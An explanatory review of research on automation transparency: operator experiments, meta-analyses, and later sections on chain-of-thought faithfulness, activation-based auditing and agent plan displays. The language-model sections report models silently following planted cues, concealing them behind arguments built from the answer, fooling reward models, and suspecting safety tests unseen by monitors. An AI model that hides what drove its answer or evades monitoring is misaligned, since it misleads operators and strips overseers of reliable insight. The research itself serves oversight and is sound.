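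Patton and colleagues recruited 128 people through an online platform for a task that required no knowledge of ships. Participants had to remember the movements of six ships, and an automatic aid highlighted the one it rated most likely to be hostile. The aid made them faster and more accurate, but still less accurate than they could have been. Half of them also saw a statement of why the aid had picked that ship, based on how it had been moving. This explanation made little difference. Participants may have had no attention left for reading it while remembering the ships' movements.

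Professionals may make better use of such information. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, experiments with experts in automated driving, soldier manoeuvres, nuclear plant control and ship navigation have generally found that transparency improves performance. In a ship navigation experiment, 34 navigators interpreted the output of an autonomous collision-avoidance system in 16 traffic situations. Four versions of the display showed different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. The navigators understood the situation better when they had more information, and they reported no extra workload. The added information was again about reasoning and projection, and any navigator would already know the system's goal.

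### Army aviators and a panel that explains takeovers

In the experiments so far, the machine gives advice and the operator acts on it. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) studied a machine that takes over part of the operator's job. Twenty-four US Army aviators did four tasks at once on a computer: watching for warning lights, answering radio calls, tracking a moving target and balancing fuel tanks. The system estimated their workload from what was happening in the tasks. If the estimate rose above an upper limit, the system took over a task or suggested doing so. If it fell below a lower limit, the system gave a task back or suggested doing so.

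Each aviator completed four ten-minute sessions, with or without an extra panel and with automatic or voluntary handovers. The panel showed the estimated workload and the two limits, and to some extent let the aviator adjust how the system made its decisions.

The limits on the panel showed the system's goal, which was to keep workload between them, and the trigger, which was the estimate crossing a limit. This experiment is therefore one of the few that added a goal to the display. But the aviators had learned how the system worked and practised with the panel beforehand, so they presumably knew the goal in the sessions without it too. The adjustable settings also complicate the comparison, because they gave the aviators something extra to do as well as to read.

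Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload, made multitasking and monitoring worse, and reduced awareness of what would happen next. They recommend leaving such panels off by default when pilots are busy. Their results table doesn't support most of these conclusions. The figures below are averages across the two kinds of handover, with the performance scores converted back so that higher is better.

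| Measure | Without panel | With panel |
|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Warning-light score | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| Workload as rated by the aviators, out of 100 | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Questions about what would happen next, out of 1 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Questions about what was going on, out of 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

Pilots with the panel multitasked better, watched the warning lights slightly better and were much better at predicting what would happen next. All three differences were statistically significant. Their workload ratings were about the same. According to the summary, only their comprehension was worse.

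The mistake about multitasking and monitoring could have happened because the researchers reversed the performance scores so that a higher number would mean more workload. A reader who forgot this would take better scores for worse ones. The reversal can't explain the disagreement about predictions, because the researchers didn't reverse those scores. Unless the table contains errors, the experiment is better evidence for the panel than against it.

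The questions also had little to do with the system's purpose. For example, aviators had to say how many seconds remained until the next workload rating (a question about the future) and which tasks the system had automated in the previous round (a comprehension question). They scored much higher on comprehension when they approved each handover themselves (0.84 versus 0.64), but people naturally remember a handover better if they approved it. The scores measure how well the aviators kept track of events, and hardly measure whether they understood why the system had acted.

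### Licensed crews in a simulated nuclear plant

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports the three most realistic of these experiments. All three used licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the operation of an entire nuclear power plant.

The first two concerned automation that controls individual components. This included controllers, protections, automatic programs and interlocks, which block an action until some condition is met. Such devices can puzzle an operator even when they work correctly. For example, a pump may not start when ordered to because an interlock requires an open inlet valve. An ordinary display might show only that the pump is off. If it showed "Start blocked, inlet valve closed" instead, the operator would know to open the valve.

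Both experiments found that crews performed better when the displays made this automation visible. In their 2022 review, van de Merwe and colleagues also report faster responses to system upsets with component-level transparency. The finding deserves more weight than most because it comes from trained crews using a realistic simulation of their own kind of plant.

The source of the crews' gain is less clear. Skraaning and Jamieson define transparency as making the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities or effects directly observable, and they describe it as a way to compensate for the hidden influence of automation. The message about the pump shows an activity and its trigger but doesn't state a goal, though an experienced operator could easily infer that the goal was to protect the pump. The results may therefore be mainly evidence for better action reports, which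 the crews of the 737 MAX also lacked.

In the third experiment, the automation carried out procedures that the crew would otherwise have performed, and separate displays represented it as an agent. This time the benefits did not appear. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in applying the principle to such agents, which many current transparency displays are meant to explain.

The third experiment differed from the others in both the automation and the way the displays presented it, so either could explain the result. When a component acts unseen, a display can give operators information they lack. An agent that follows a procedure may leave much less to explain, because licensed operators know their procedures and can usually tell what a step is for. The separate displays may also have drawn operators' attention away from the plant. The crews in this simulator did not face an agent with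 an aim outside their procedures, which would be a different case.

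## What the pooled studies say, and why they disagree

Researchers have tried to determine what transparency does by combining experiments like these. For a systematic review, they set the search terms and the rules for including studies in advance, then report on every study that qualifies. For a meta-analysis, they also convert the results to a common scale and average them. They have used both methods to study transparency and reached conflicting conclusions. Very few of the experiments they reviewed involved a machine whose goal the operator didn't know.

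### Seventeen studies out of 1,714 records

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched three databases for peer-reviewed experiments, published between January 2000 and January 2021, on transparency in safety-critical work. They found 1,714 records, screened 1,575 after removing duplicates, read 59 papers in full and kept 17. Just over half of the 17 had a military setting, and eight used the SAT model. The results varied with the participants' task.

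| Participants' task | Studies | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the machine's proposals | 6 | Too little data | No change | Usually more accurate, sometimes faster and sometimes slower |
| Supervising the machine and stepping in | 5 | Better or unchanged | Mostly lower | Mostly better |
| Only watching the machine | 6 | Mixed | Mixed | Hardly measured |

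The table summarises a count of findings. Van de Merwe and colleagues could not calculate averages because some papers gave few statistics or none. A count doesn't show how large a benefit is, and it gives a study with 10 participants as much weight as one with 176. Twelve of the 17 studies used students or other people without relevant expertise.

The method of measurement also affected the results. In one experiment, participants showed better situation awareness on a test of what they knew, but not in their ratings of their own awareness.

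Van de Merwe and colleagues also limited the evidence by excluding technical reports and anything published before 2000. This ruled out the MD-11 experiment, which came closer than most to testing a display of the goal. The oldest study they included dates from 2014.

Two smaller reviews from 2020 had already shown how much a review's conclusions can depend on the choice of studies and models. Bhaskara and others examined five experiments and found emerging evidence that transparency helps people use automation accurately. Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson also examined five, including two from the other review, and judged the evidence for the main transparency models incomplete or inconclusive.

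### Two averages that clash

Meta-analysts often measure effects with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a moderate one and 0.8 a large one.

The most favourable result comes from *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023). According to Pharmer and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the meta-analysis, transparency produced a large gain in accuracy and a medium gain in speed. It also improved situation awareness and made people depend more on the automation. The analysis covered automation failures as well as normal operation.

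A doctoral thesis from the same year, Rajabiyazdi's *The Effects of Automation Transparency on Human Performance* (2023), reaches a different conclusion. In *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, a talk about this research, Rajabiyazdi reports little evidence that transparency works as a general design principle. According to the talk, the Sargent analysis covered 81 studies. Rajabiyazdi found 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance, but the main pooled result comes from ten studies. According to Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, these ten do not support the conclusion that transparency improves performance on average, which is a weaker claim than saying it has no benefit.

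### Numbers and spread

A pool of ten studies can easily miss a real gain. Rajabiyazdi and the more recent meta-analysts used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect varies between studies. The model weights each study by 1/(*v* + τ²), where *v* is the uncertainty due to its limited sample and τ² is the variance of the true effects between studies.

Suppose ten experiments with 54 people each have an average effect of 0.3, and the true effects have a standard deviation (τ) of 0.5. With two equal groups, *v* is about 4/54 = 0.074. The calculation is then:

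- standard error of the average = √((0.5² + 0.074)/10) = 0.18
- 95% confidence interval = 0.3 ± 1.96 × 0.18, or −0.05 to 0.65

The interval includes zero, so the reviewer cannot conclude there is an average gain. With 81 such experiments, the interval would run from 0.18 to 0.42, and the same average would be clear evidence of a gain.

The number of studies is probably only part of the explanation. If the average in this example had been 0.8, even ten experiments would have given an interval of 0.45 to 1.15, well above zero. Rajabiyazdi's ten studies therefore probably had a smaller average effect than Sargent and colleagues found for accuracy, or their results varied much more than the invented ones.

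A designer planning a new display has a further problem, because the new system may be unlike the average one. In the example with ten experiments and an average of 0.3, a 95% prediction interval for the true effect in the next system runs from about −0.9 to 1.5, so the new display could help a great deal or do serious harm.

That much variation is realistic. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pools 370 effect sizes from research on people working with AI, a much broader topic than transparency. The estimated τ² for people with AI help compared with people working alone was 0.40, which makes the standard deviation of the true effects about 0.63.

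### Different studies, outcomes and displays

Rajabiyazdi included only randomised controlled trials and sorted them by whether the display added one, two, or more types of information about the automation. The ten pooled studies seem to come from the first group. According to Pharmer and colleagues, the Sargent analysis covered several forms of transparency, including the raw data behind the machine's advice, ratings of its confidence and advance instructions about its algorithm. If displays help mainly when they add several types of information, the two analyses could get different results without either being wrong.

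The mixture of displays matters because some forms of transparency seem to work much less well than others. Confidence labels, for example, brought no overall benefit in the experiments with uninhabited vehicles and ships, so including many such studies would lower a pooled average. Some researchers define transparency more broadly. Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026), in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, told some participants about a bias in a simulated machine-learning system and counted this as transparency. The disclosure had no effect on trust ratings or on the brain responses they measured. A future meta-analyst could reasonably pool this experiment with the nuclear control-room studies, although the two have very little in common.

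The choice of outcome can also change the answer. In the first experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, the fullest display raised acceptance of good advice by four percentage points but did not significantly change rejection of bad advice. A reviewer who looked only at rejection of bad advice would find no significant gain. If rejection stayed exactly the same, overall accuracy would rise by 3.2 percentage points with an aid that is right 80% of the time, but by only 2 points with one that is right half the time.

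Rajabiyazdi's result is less reliable because incomplete reporting kept some studies out of the pool. Rajabiyazdi had also not yet assessed the quality of the studies or the risk of publication bias, the tendency for researchers to publish successes more often than failures. Publication bias normally makes an average look too favourable, so correcting for it would be unlikely to turn the ten-study result into a clear gain, but it could shrink the gain that Sargent and colleagues found.

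### A newer pool from one laboratory

In 2025 Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of their laboratory's experiments on uninhabited vehicles. Two of the experiments were new and had not clearly shown that the fullest display made people better at telling good advice from bad. The team included them because pooling only the successes would mislead designers.

On average, the fuller display helped people tell good advice from bad and decide faster, and it made the task feel less demanding. People also trusted the aid more and found it more usable. But their accuracy improved because they accepted more good advice. They became more inclined to agree with the aid and got no better at rejecting its mistakes.

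The effect appears to be modest. When Tatasciore and colleagues worked out how many participants they needed, they assumed an effect on accuracy of 0.43, based on their laboratory's earlier work. This is just below a moderate effect and much smaller than the large gain in the Sargent analysis.

These experiments are easier to compare than those in the broader reviews because they all used much the same task. For the same reason, they don't show whether the benefit carries over to an autopilot or a refinery controller. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, from the same laboratory, notes that its gains were more consistent than those in the vast majority of studies in earlier reviews.

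Overall, the evidence suggests that transparency benefits people who judge a machine's proposals, though unevenly. Designers have much less reason to expect the same benefit from a display just because it is called transparent.

### The goal was usually there all along

Whichever average is closer to the truth, it probably doesn't measure the effect of leaving out the goal. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that all 17 studies compared less information with more. In SAT-based studies, the comparison normally starts from Level 1, which already includes the goal, so it tests only what people gain from adding reasoning or projections.

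The conditions of several experiments that the reviews cover, or that belong to the same line of research, show how far this holds.

| Experiment | What participants had with the lesser display | What the fuller display added | Was the goal missing at first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues, vehicle plans | Basic plan and the agent's intent | Reasoning, then predicted outcomes and uncertainty | No |
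| Robot mule | Status and current goal | Motivators, predictions and uncertainty | Only the broader goals |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, choice of vehicle | Weights, and knowledge of the aid's goals | The aid's calculation and the projected effects of hazards | No |
| Gegoff and colleagues, choice of vehicle | Goals and reasoning (Levels 1 and 2) | More detail on the calculation and projected outcomes (Level 3) | No |
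| Skraaning and Jamieson, plant components | Ordinary control-room displays | Automatic activity and spoken messages about it | Not tested separately |
| Du and colleagues, self-driving car | No explanation | Trigger and action | Neither version stated it |

The pattern is clearest in the SAT-based experiments. Gegoff and colleagues left out a Level 1 display because it had consistently produced poor results in earlier research. Those earlier results suggest that knowing a machine's goal isn't enough to judge its advice, but they don't show that people can do without knowing the goal.

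The robot mule study is a partial exception, because the motivators it added as reasoning are really broader goals, and any benefit from that step could have come from learning such a goal. Later displays also added predictions and uncertainty, so the benefit of a fuller display could have come from those instead.

The argument is weaker for the nine of the 17 studies that did not use the SAT model. Skraaning and Jamieson, for instance, treat goals as only one of several things that a transparent display can show. In their second experiment, nuclear crews reported better situation awareness when spoken messages told them what equipment had failed and why than when messages reported only the failure or there were no messages. The experiment compared "what" with "why", but the "why" was the cause of a failure, which is closer to a trigger than to a goal.

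Leaving the goal off the screen doesn't ensure that participants are unaware of it. Participants in the vehicle experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues watched 25 minutes of training on the task and another 20 on the first set of trials. If researchers explain an aid's purpose in training, they have told participants the goal, even if no display shows it. To test what happens when operators don't know the goal, researchers would also have to leave it out of the instructions and make sure that participants couldn't easily guess it.

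Rajabiyazdi's method sorts comparisons by the information added, so a meta-analyst could use it to pool only experiments where the added information was the goal. The ten-study average instead treats different types of information as equivalent.

Two of the 17 studies added a purpose or an intention. In the first, by Guznov and others, participants supervised a simple robot and put it back on its track when it strayed. In the more basic version, the robot gave messages such as "I see an obstacle on the right, so I am turning left". The fuller version added "in order to avoid a collision". Van de Merwe and colleagues class this phrase as a projected outcome, but it also states a goal. The addition did not improve situation awareness or performance. Workload increased, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading.

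Like the kitchen robot survey, this is evidence against stating an obvious goal, but it provides little evidence about a goal that somebody else has set.

In the second study, by Panganiban, Matthews and Long, an automated wingman helped to counter missile threats. Participants reported less workload when it told them it intended to support them and correct their errors. The study did not measure performance, so it is unclear whether the messages improved it. The messages were also general promises of help, much like the soothing words that Jin and colleagues added to a car's explanations. They did not explain a manoeuvre that served a goal the participant had not known about.

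## Whether the reason a machine displays is the real one

In experiments like the one with the automated wingman, researchers write the machine's messages and can make sure they are true. A machine in real use has to produce its own messages, and how much an operator can trust them depends on how the machine works.

An autopilot that runs on written rules might level off at 12,000 feet because the route contains an altitude limit. The software stores 12,000 as its target, with a code showing that the number came from the route, and uses that same target to steer the aircraft. A display that reads these values can show "Holding 12,000 feet, route limit", and the message will be true unless the display is faulty. A more general goal can be spread over hundreds of rules, so engineers may have to work it out, but they can check their answer against those rules.

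A language model has no such rules to check. It learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Suppose a refinery uses one to rank repair requests, and it puts pump 7 first and writes "Vibration is rising". That may be the real reason, or the model may have favoured the pump because the request carried the plant manager's name. Billions of learned numbers, none of them labelled as a goal, produce both the ranking and the sentence about vibration.

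The refinery's engineers could delete the manager's name and run the request again. If pump 7 dropped to fourth place, they would know that the name had affected the ranking and was missing from the stated reason.

### Planting a cue

Researchers use the same idea in reverse, by adding something that ought not to matter. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. The reasoning is "faithful" if it reflects what actually drove the answer. A typical test has four steps:

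1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the answer in the cue.
4. Count how often the written reasoning in those cases acknowledges the cue.

If 30 answers change when a cue is added and the model's reasoning acknowledges the cue in 12 of them, the score is 40%. But models sometimes change their answers for no visible reason. If five of the 30 would have changed to the same answer without the cue, the cue influenced only 25 answers and the score should be 48%. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to give the planted answer by chance, and by including only questions that the model gets right without the cue.

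These tests measure whether a model's reasoning mentions the planted cue that triggered its answer, not whether it states the model's goal. The closest they come to testing for a stated goal is a cue that reveals which answer an automatic grader expects. A model that follows this cue may be aiming for a good mark instead of the right answer, or it may be treating the grader's answer as evidence of what is right.

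Models vary widely in how often they acknowledge a cue that changed their answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and others found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports these results and a much larger test of 12 models with publicly available weights. Young gave each model 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a cue and then with each of six kinds, for a total of 41,832 runs. The models acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where it changed their answer, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge cues more often.

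DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% this time, almost twice its earlier result. Young suggests that the cues were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the first test, and that the new scoring accepted more kinds of acknowledgement. An absolute score therefore means little without the details of the test.

Young's results show how much the scoring method matters. One method had another language model judge whether the reasoning depended on the cue. The other first searched for telltale phrases, such as a mention of the professor, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

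| What the cue claimed | Acknowledged, single judge | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

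Young concludes from the first column that models are least open about social pressure, such as an expert's opinion, but the professor has the highest score in the second column. A model can mention the professor and then present its answer as the result of independent reasoning. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a judge may not. The stricter count seems more useful for an operator, because a passing mention doesn't reveal that the answer would have been different without the professor.

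The operator may also never see the reasoning. Many products show only the final answer, or a summary. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found signs of the cue in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar split across 10,506 influenced cases:

- Both the reasoning and the answer mentioned the cue in 32.4%.
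- Only the reasoning mentioned it in 55.4%.
- Only the answer mentioned it in 0.5%.
- Neither mentioned it in 11.8%.

The two sets of figures are so similar that they may come from overlapping data. Young infers that models recognise the influence and suppress it in their answers. A keyword count isn't enough to show this, because a short answer leaves out most of the working anyway. Either way, a display that shows only the answer will usually omit the cue.

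Some researchers object to the test itself. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the cue. In one example, a model must decide whether a coin can be transported along a sea of mercury. Without a cue, the model writes that the mercury would resist the coin, and answers no. With a cue attributed to a professor, it writes that mercury flows easily and would carry the coin, and answers yes. On this view, those steps may really have led to the second answer, and the model left out only the cue that prompted them. That is a fair description, but an operator would see only an argument about viscosity and wouldn't know that the cue had reversed the answer.

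### Working that a model can't skip

Scott Emmons and others proposed a limit to the problem in 2025. A model that can reach an answer in a single step can write any justification afterwards. If the task is too hard to solve in one step, the model has to do some of the work in writing, where people can read it.

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested whether the reasons models display are the real ones, using 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models were given either an easy cue, which was a wrong answer planted in the text around the question, or a hard cue, which was a small puzzle that led to a wrong answer. One such puzzle sets A = 0, B = 1 and so on, and uses the expression (X + D) mod 4. X + D is 23 + 3 = 26, and dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which corresponds to option C.

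With the easy cue, every model silently chose the planted answer more often than it chose that answer without a cue. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for two of the open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With the hard cue, the excess fell close to zero for most models. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-122B at 17 points, although it received a different kind of puzzle. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed the hard cue but nearly always disclosed it.

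The models might have ignored the hard cue because they couldn't solve it, or because they were less willing to use it once they had to work it out openly. Dhoot and colleagues say their experiment can't tell which. In another part of the study, nearly all the models solved nearly all the puzzles when they could write out their working, so inability is the less likely explanation.

This is encouraging for anyone trying to catch a machine in complicated misbehaviour. It's less helpful for an ordinary display, since the pump ranking needs no arithmetic. Which tasks are hard also depends on the model. Most of the models needed written working to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 did almost as well without it.

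Newer models seem able to do more reasoning without writing it out. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model reasons without writing and how far it can control what it writes. Better initial training and some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing, while later training can increase its control over what it writes. OpenAI calls the measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

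Training can also change how a model handles a cue. Dhoot and colleagues gave 100 questions to successive versions of OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its intermediate stages. After training on example answers, the model followed the easy cue 19% of the time and often admitted it, with lines such as "the metadata says the answer is C". After the next stage, which trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, it followed the cue less often (15%) but concealed this in 57% of those cases, up from 43%. It tended to look for an argument that led to the planted answer and present it as its own insight, without describing the conflict between that answer and its own result.

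Automatic graders may encourage this habit. Developers use programs called reward models to score answers during training, and *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) finds that leading reward models are easily misled by reasoning that a model builds around a leaked answer. Such reasoning often reads more fluently than honest reasoning and gets higher scores. OLMo 3 is only one family of models, though. Its last stage of training reduced cue-following to 10% but did not significantly change the rate of concealment.

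### Reading the machine's internal activity

Another approach is to examine the model's internal computation instead of what it writes. Between reading a text and replying, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers have begun to train other models to translate these numbers into plain language.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that uses two extra copies of the model. The first turns an activation into a short text. The second sees only that text and tries to rebuild the original numbers:

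activation → text → rebuilt activation

Training rewards the pair of models for making the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. If the two match closely, the text must have carried much of the information in the original. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that nothing in this training explicitly rewards text that is true or that people can understand. But they found that the texts became more informative as training went on.

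One of Anthropic's tests resembles the search for a hidden goal more closely than tests with planted cues do. Researchers trained a model to have a single hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips, and an automated auditor had to find that motivation. Without access to the data used to train the habits, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the translations and less than 3% of the time with other tools. That is a large improvement, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts, even though the researchers had given the model a motivation to find.

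Anthropic also used the method to check whether its models treated safety tests as real. In a test of destructive behaviour while coding, the translations suggested that the model suspected a test 16% of the time, though it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and below 1% in ordinary conversations. The low rate in conversations suggests that the method wasn't producing false signs of suspicion everywhere. But test problems are often recognisable as tests, and a translation may reflect this even if the suspicion didn't affect what the model did.

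The translations are sometimes wrong. One mentioned a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text the model had read. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the rate of such verifiably false claims does not fall with training. People can catch this kind of error by rereading the text, but they can't check a claim about the model's motive that way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across translations and tries to confirm them by other methods.

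A related tool, the activation oracle, answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, found that these oracles matched or beat the best existing methods on auditing tests. But the oracles answer in plain sentences that don't indicate how certain they are, as *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes. An operator needs to know this because, as with the tunnel robot, a display is worth following only if it is right often enough.

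By December 2026, according to Lindsey, Anthropic was monitoring its models in use with systems based on tools that translate activations into text. The team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. The tools are also far from ready for use in a dashboard. The method in Anthropic's May paper generates hundreds of words or word fragments for each activation it reads, so it takes too much computation to run on every step of a long task.

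### What a false reason does to people

When people can tell that an explanation is wrong, they trust the machine less, even if it is working well. In Kaufman and Kirsh's *What Did My Car Say?*, 232 people took simulated rides in an automated car whose explanations were accurate or had a low or high level of error. The car drove the same way in all three cases. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) gives the averages.

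| Explanations | Comfort with relying on the car | Chose to rely on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.59 | 29% |
| Low error | 3.48 | 16% |
| High error | 2.71 | 7% |

The percentages are converted from the original averages, which put a yes-or-no choice on a scale from 1 to 10. People also rated the car's driving as worse when its explanations were wrong, especially in situations that could do more harm.

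Their reaction makes sense if the same system produces the driving and the explanation. A car that reports a cyclist where there is none may well have falsely detected one, and may brake for a nonexistent cyclist next time. If a separate program writes the explanations, a mistake in one is much weaker evidence of a problem with the driving, and the passenger could take over from a car that was driving properly. The passenger can't tell from the message which kind of system the car uses.

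Conversely, a plausible reason can lead people to accept a bad decision. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and others found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, whether or not they were correct. The experiments with uninhabited vehicles found no clear rise in acceptance of bad advice, but their fullest display showed the aid's actual calculation, which participants could check. People can't check the actual calculation from an argument built backwards from the answer, like those OLMo 3 produced.

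False reasons therefore seem to do the most harm when they are convincing. Kaufman and Kirsh's passengers at least became more cautious, but an operator who reads a fluent, false account of why the machine is right has less reason to check the machine than one who reads no explanation.

### Software agents that show their plans

Language models now also run software agents, which carry out multi-step tasks for users. The reasons an agent displays may not be the real ones, so it may be safer to show what it is about to do, which the user can compare with what it then does.

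*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) studies an assistant that first writes a plan in steps, then turns each step into one action, such as setting an alarm. Before each action, the user can approve it, comment on it to get a new proposal, or specify a different one. The display shows what the agent will do next, while the user can still step in. Its accuracy doesn't depend on the agent giving its real reasons, as long as the software carries out the action shown.

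Users also need a convenient way to change the plan. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) compares two versions of a planning tool, and every participant used both. The screens were similar, but one version let people comment on a particular part of the plan and rearrange its structure. The comparison measures how better controls affect people's speed, effort and success, and provides little evidence about what the display should contain.

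In the *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) study, every participant valued reviewing the model's reasoning before seeing its answer. They wanted to understand the reasoning, but when it appeared as one long text, its length kept them from engaging with it. *Interactive Reasoning* instead presents the reasoning as a tree that people can explore and edit. The researchers concede that simple or low-stakes questions may not need the tree, or any displayed reasoning at all.

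*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) tested a planning tool in which a language model gave explanations in conversation. People rated this version significantly better than the basic one. They also reached an acceptable plan in fewer attempts, but this was only a trend. Those who used the conversations more did better at the task, perhaps because the explanations helped, or perhaps because more diligent people both asked more questions and planned better.

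In these studies the users gave the agent its task, so they already knew its main goal. An employee, however, might not know that their company had also instructed its purchasing agent to favour certain suppliers. If the agent displayed the plan "Order 40 valves from supplier B", the employee would have time to object but would see no reason to unless the display also revealed that instruction.
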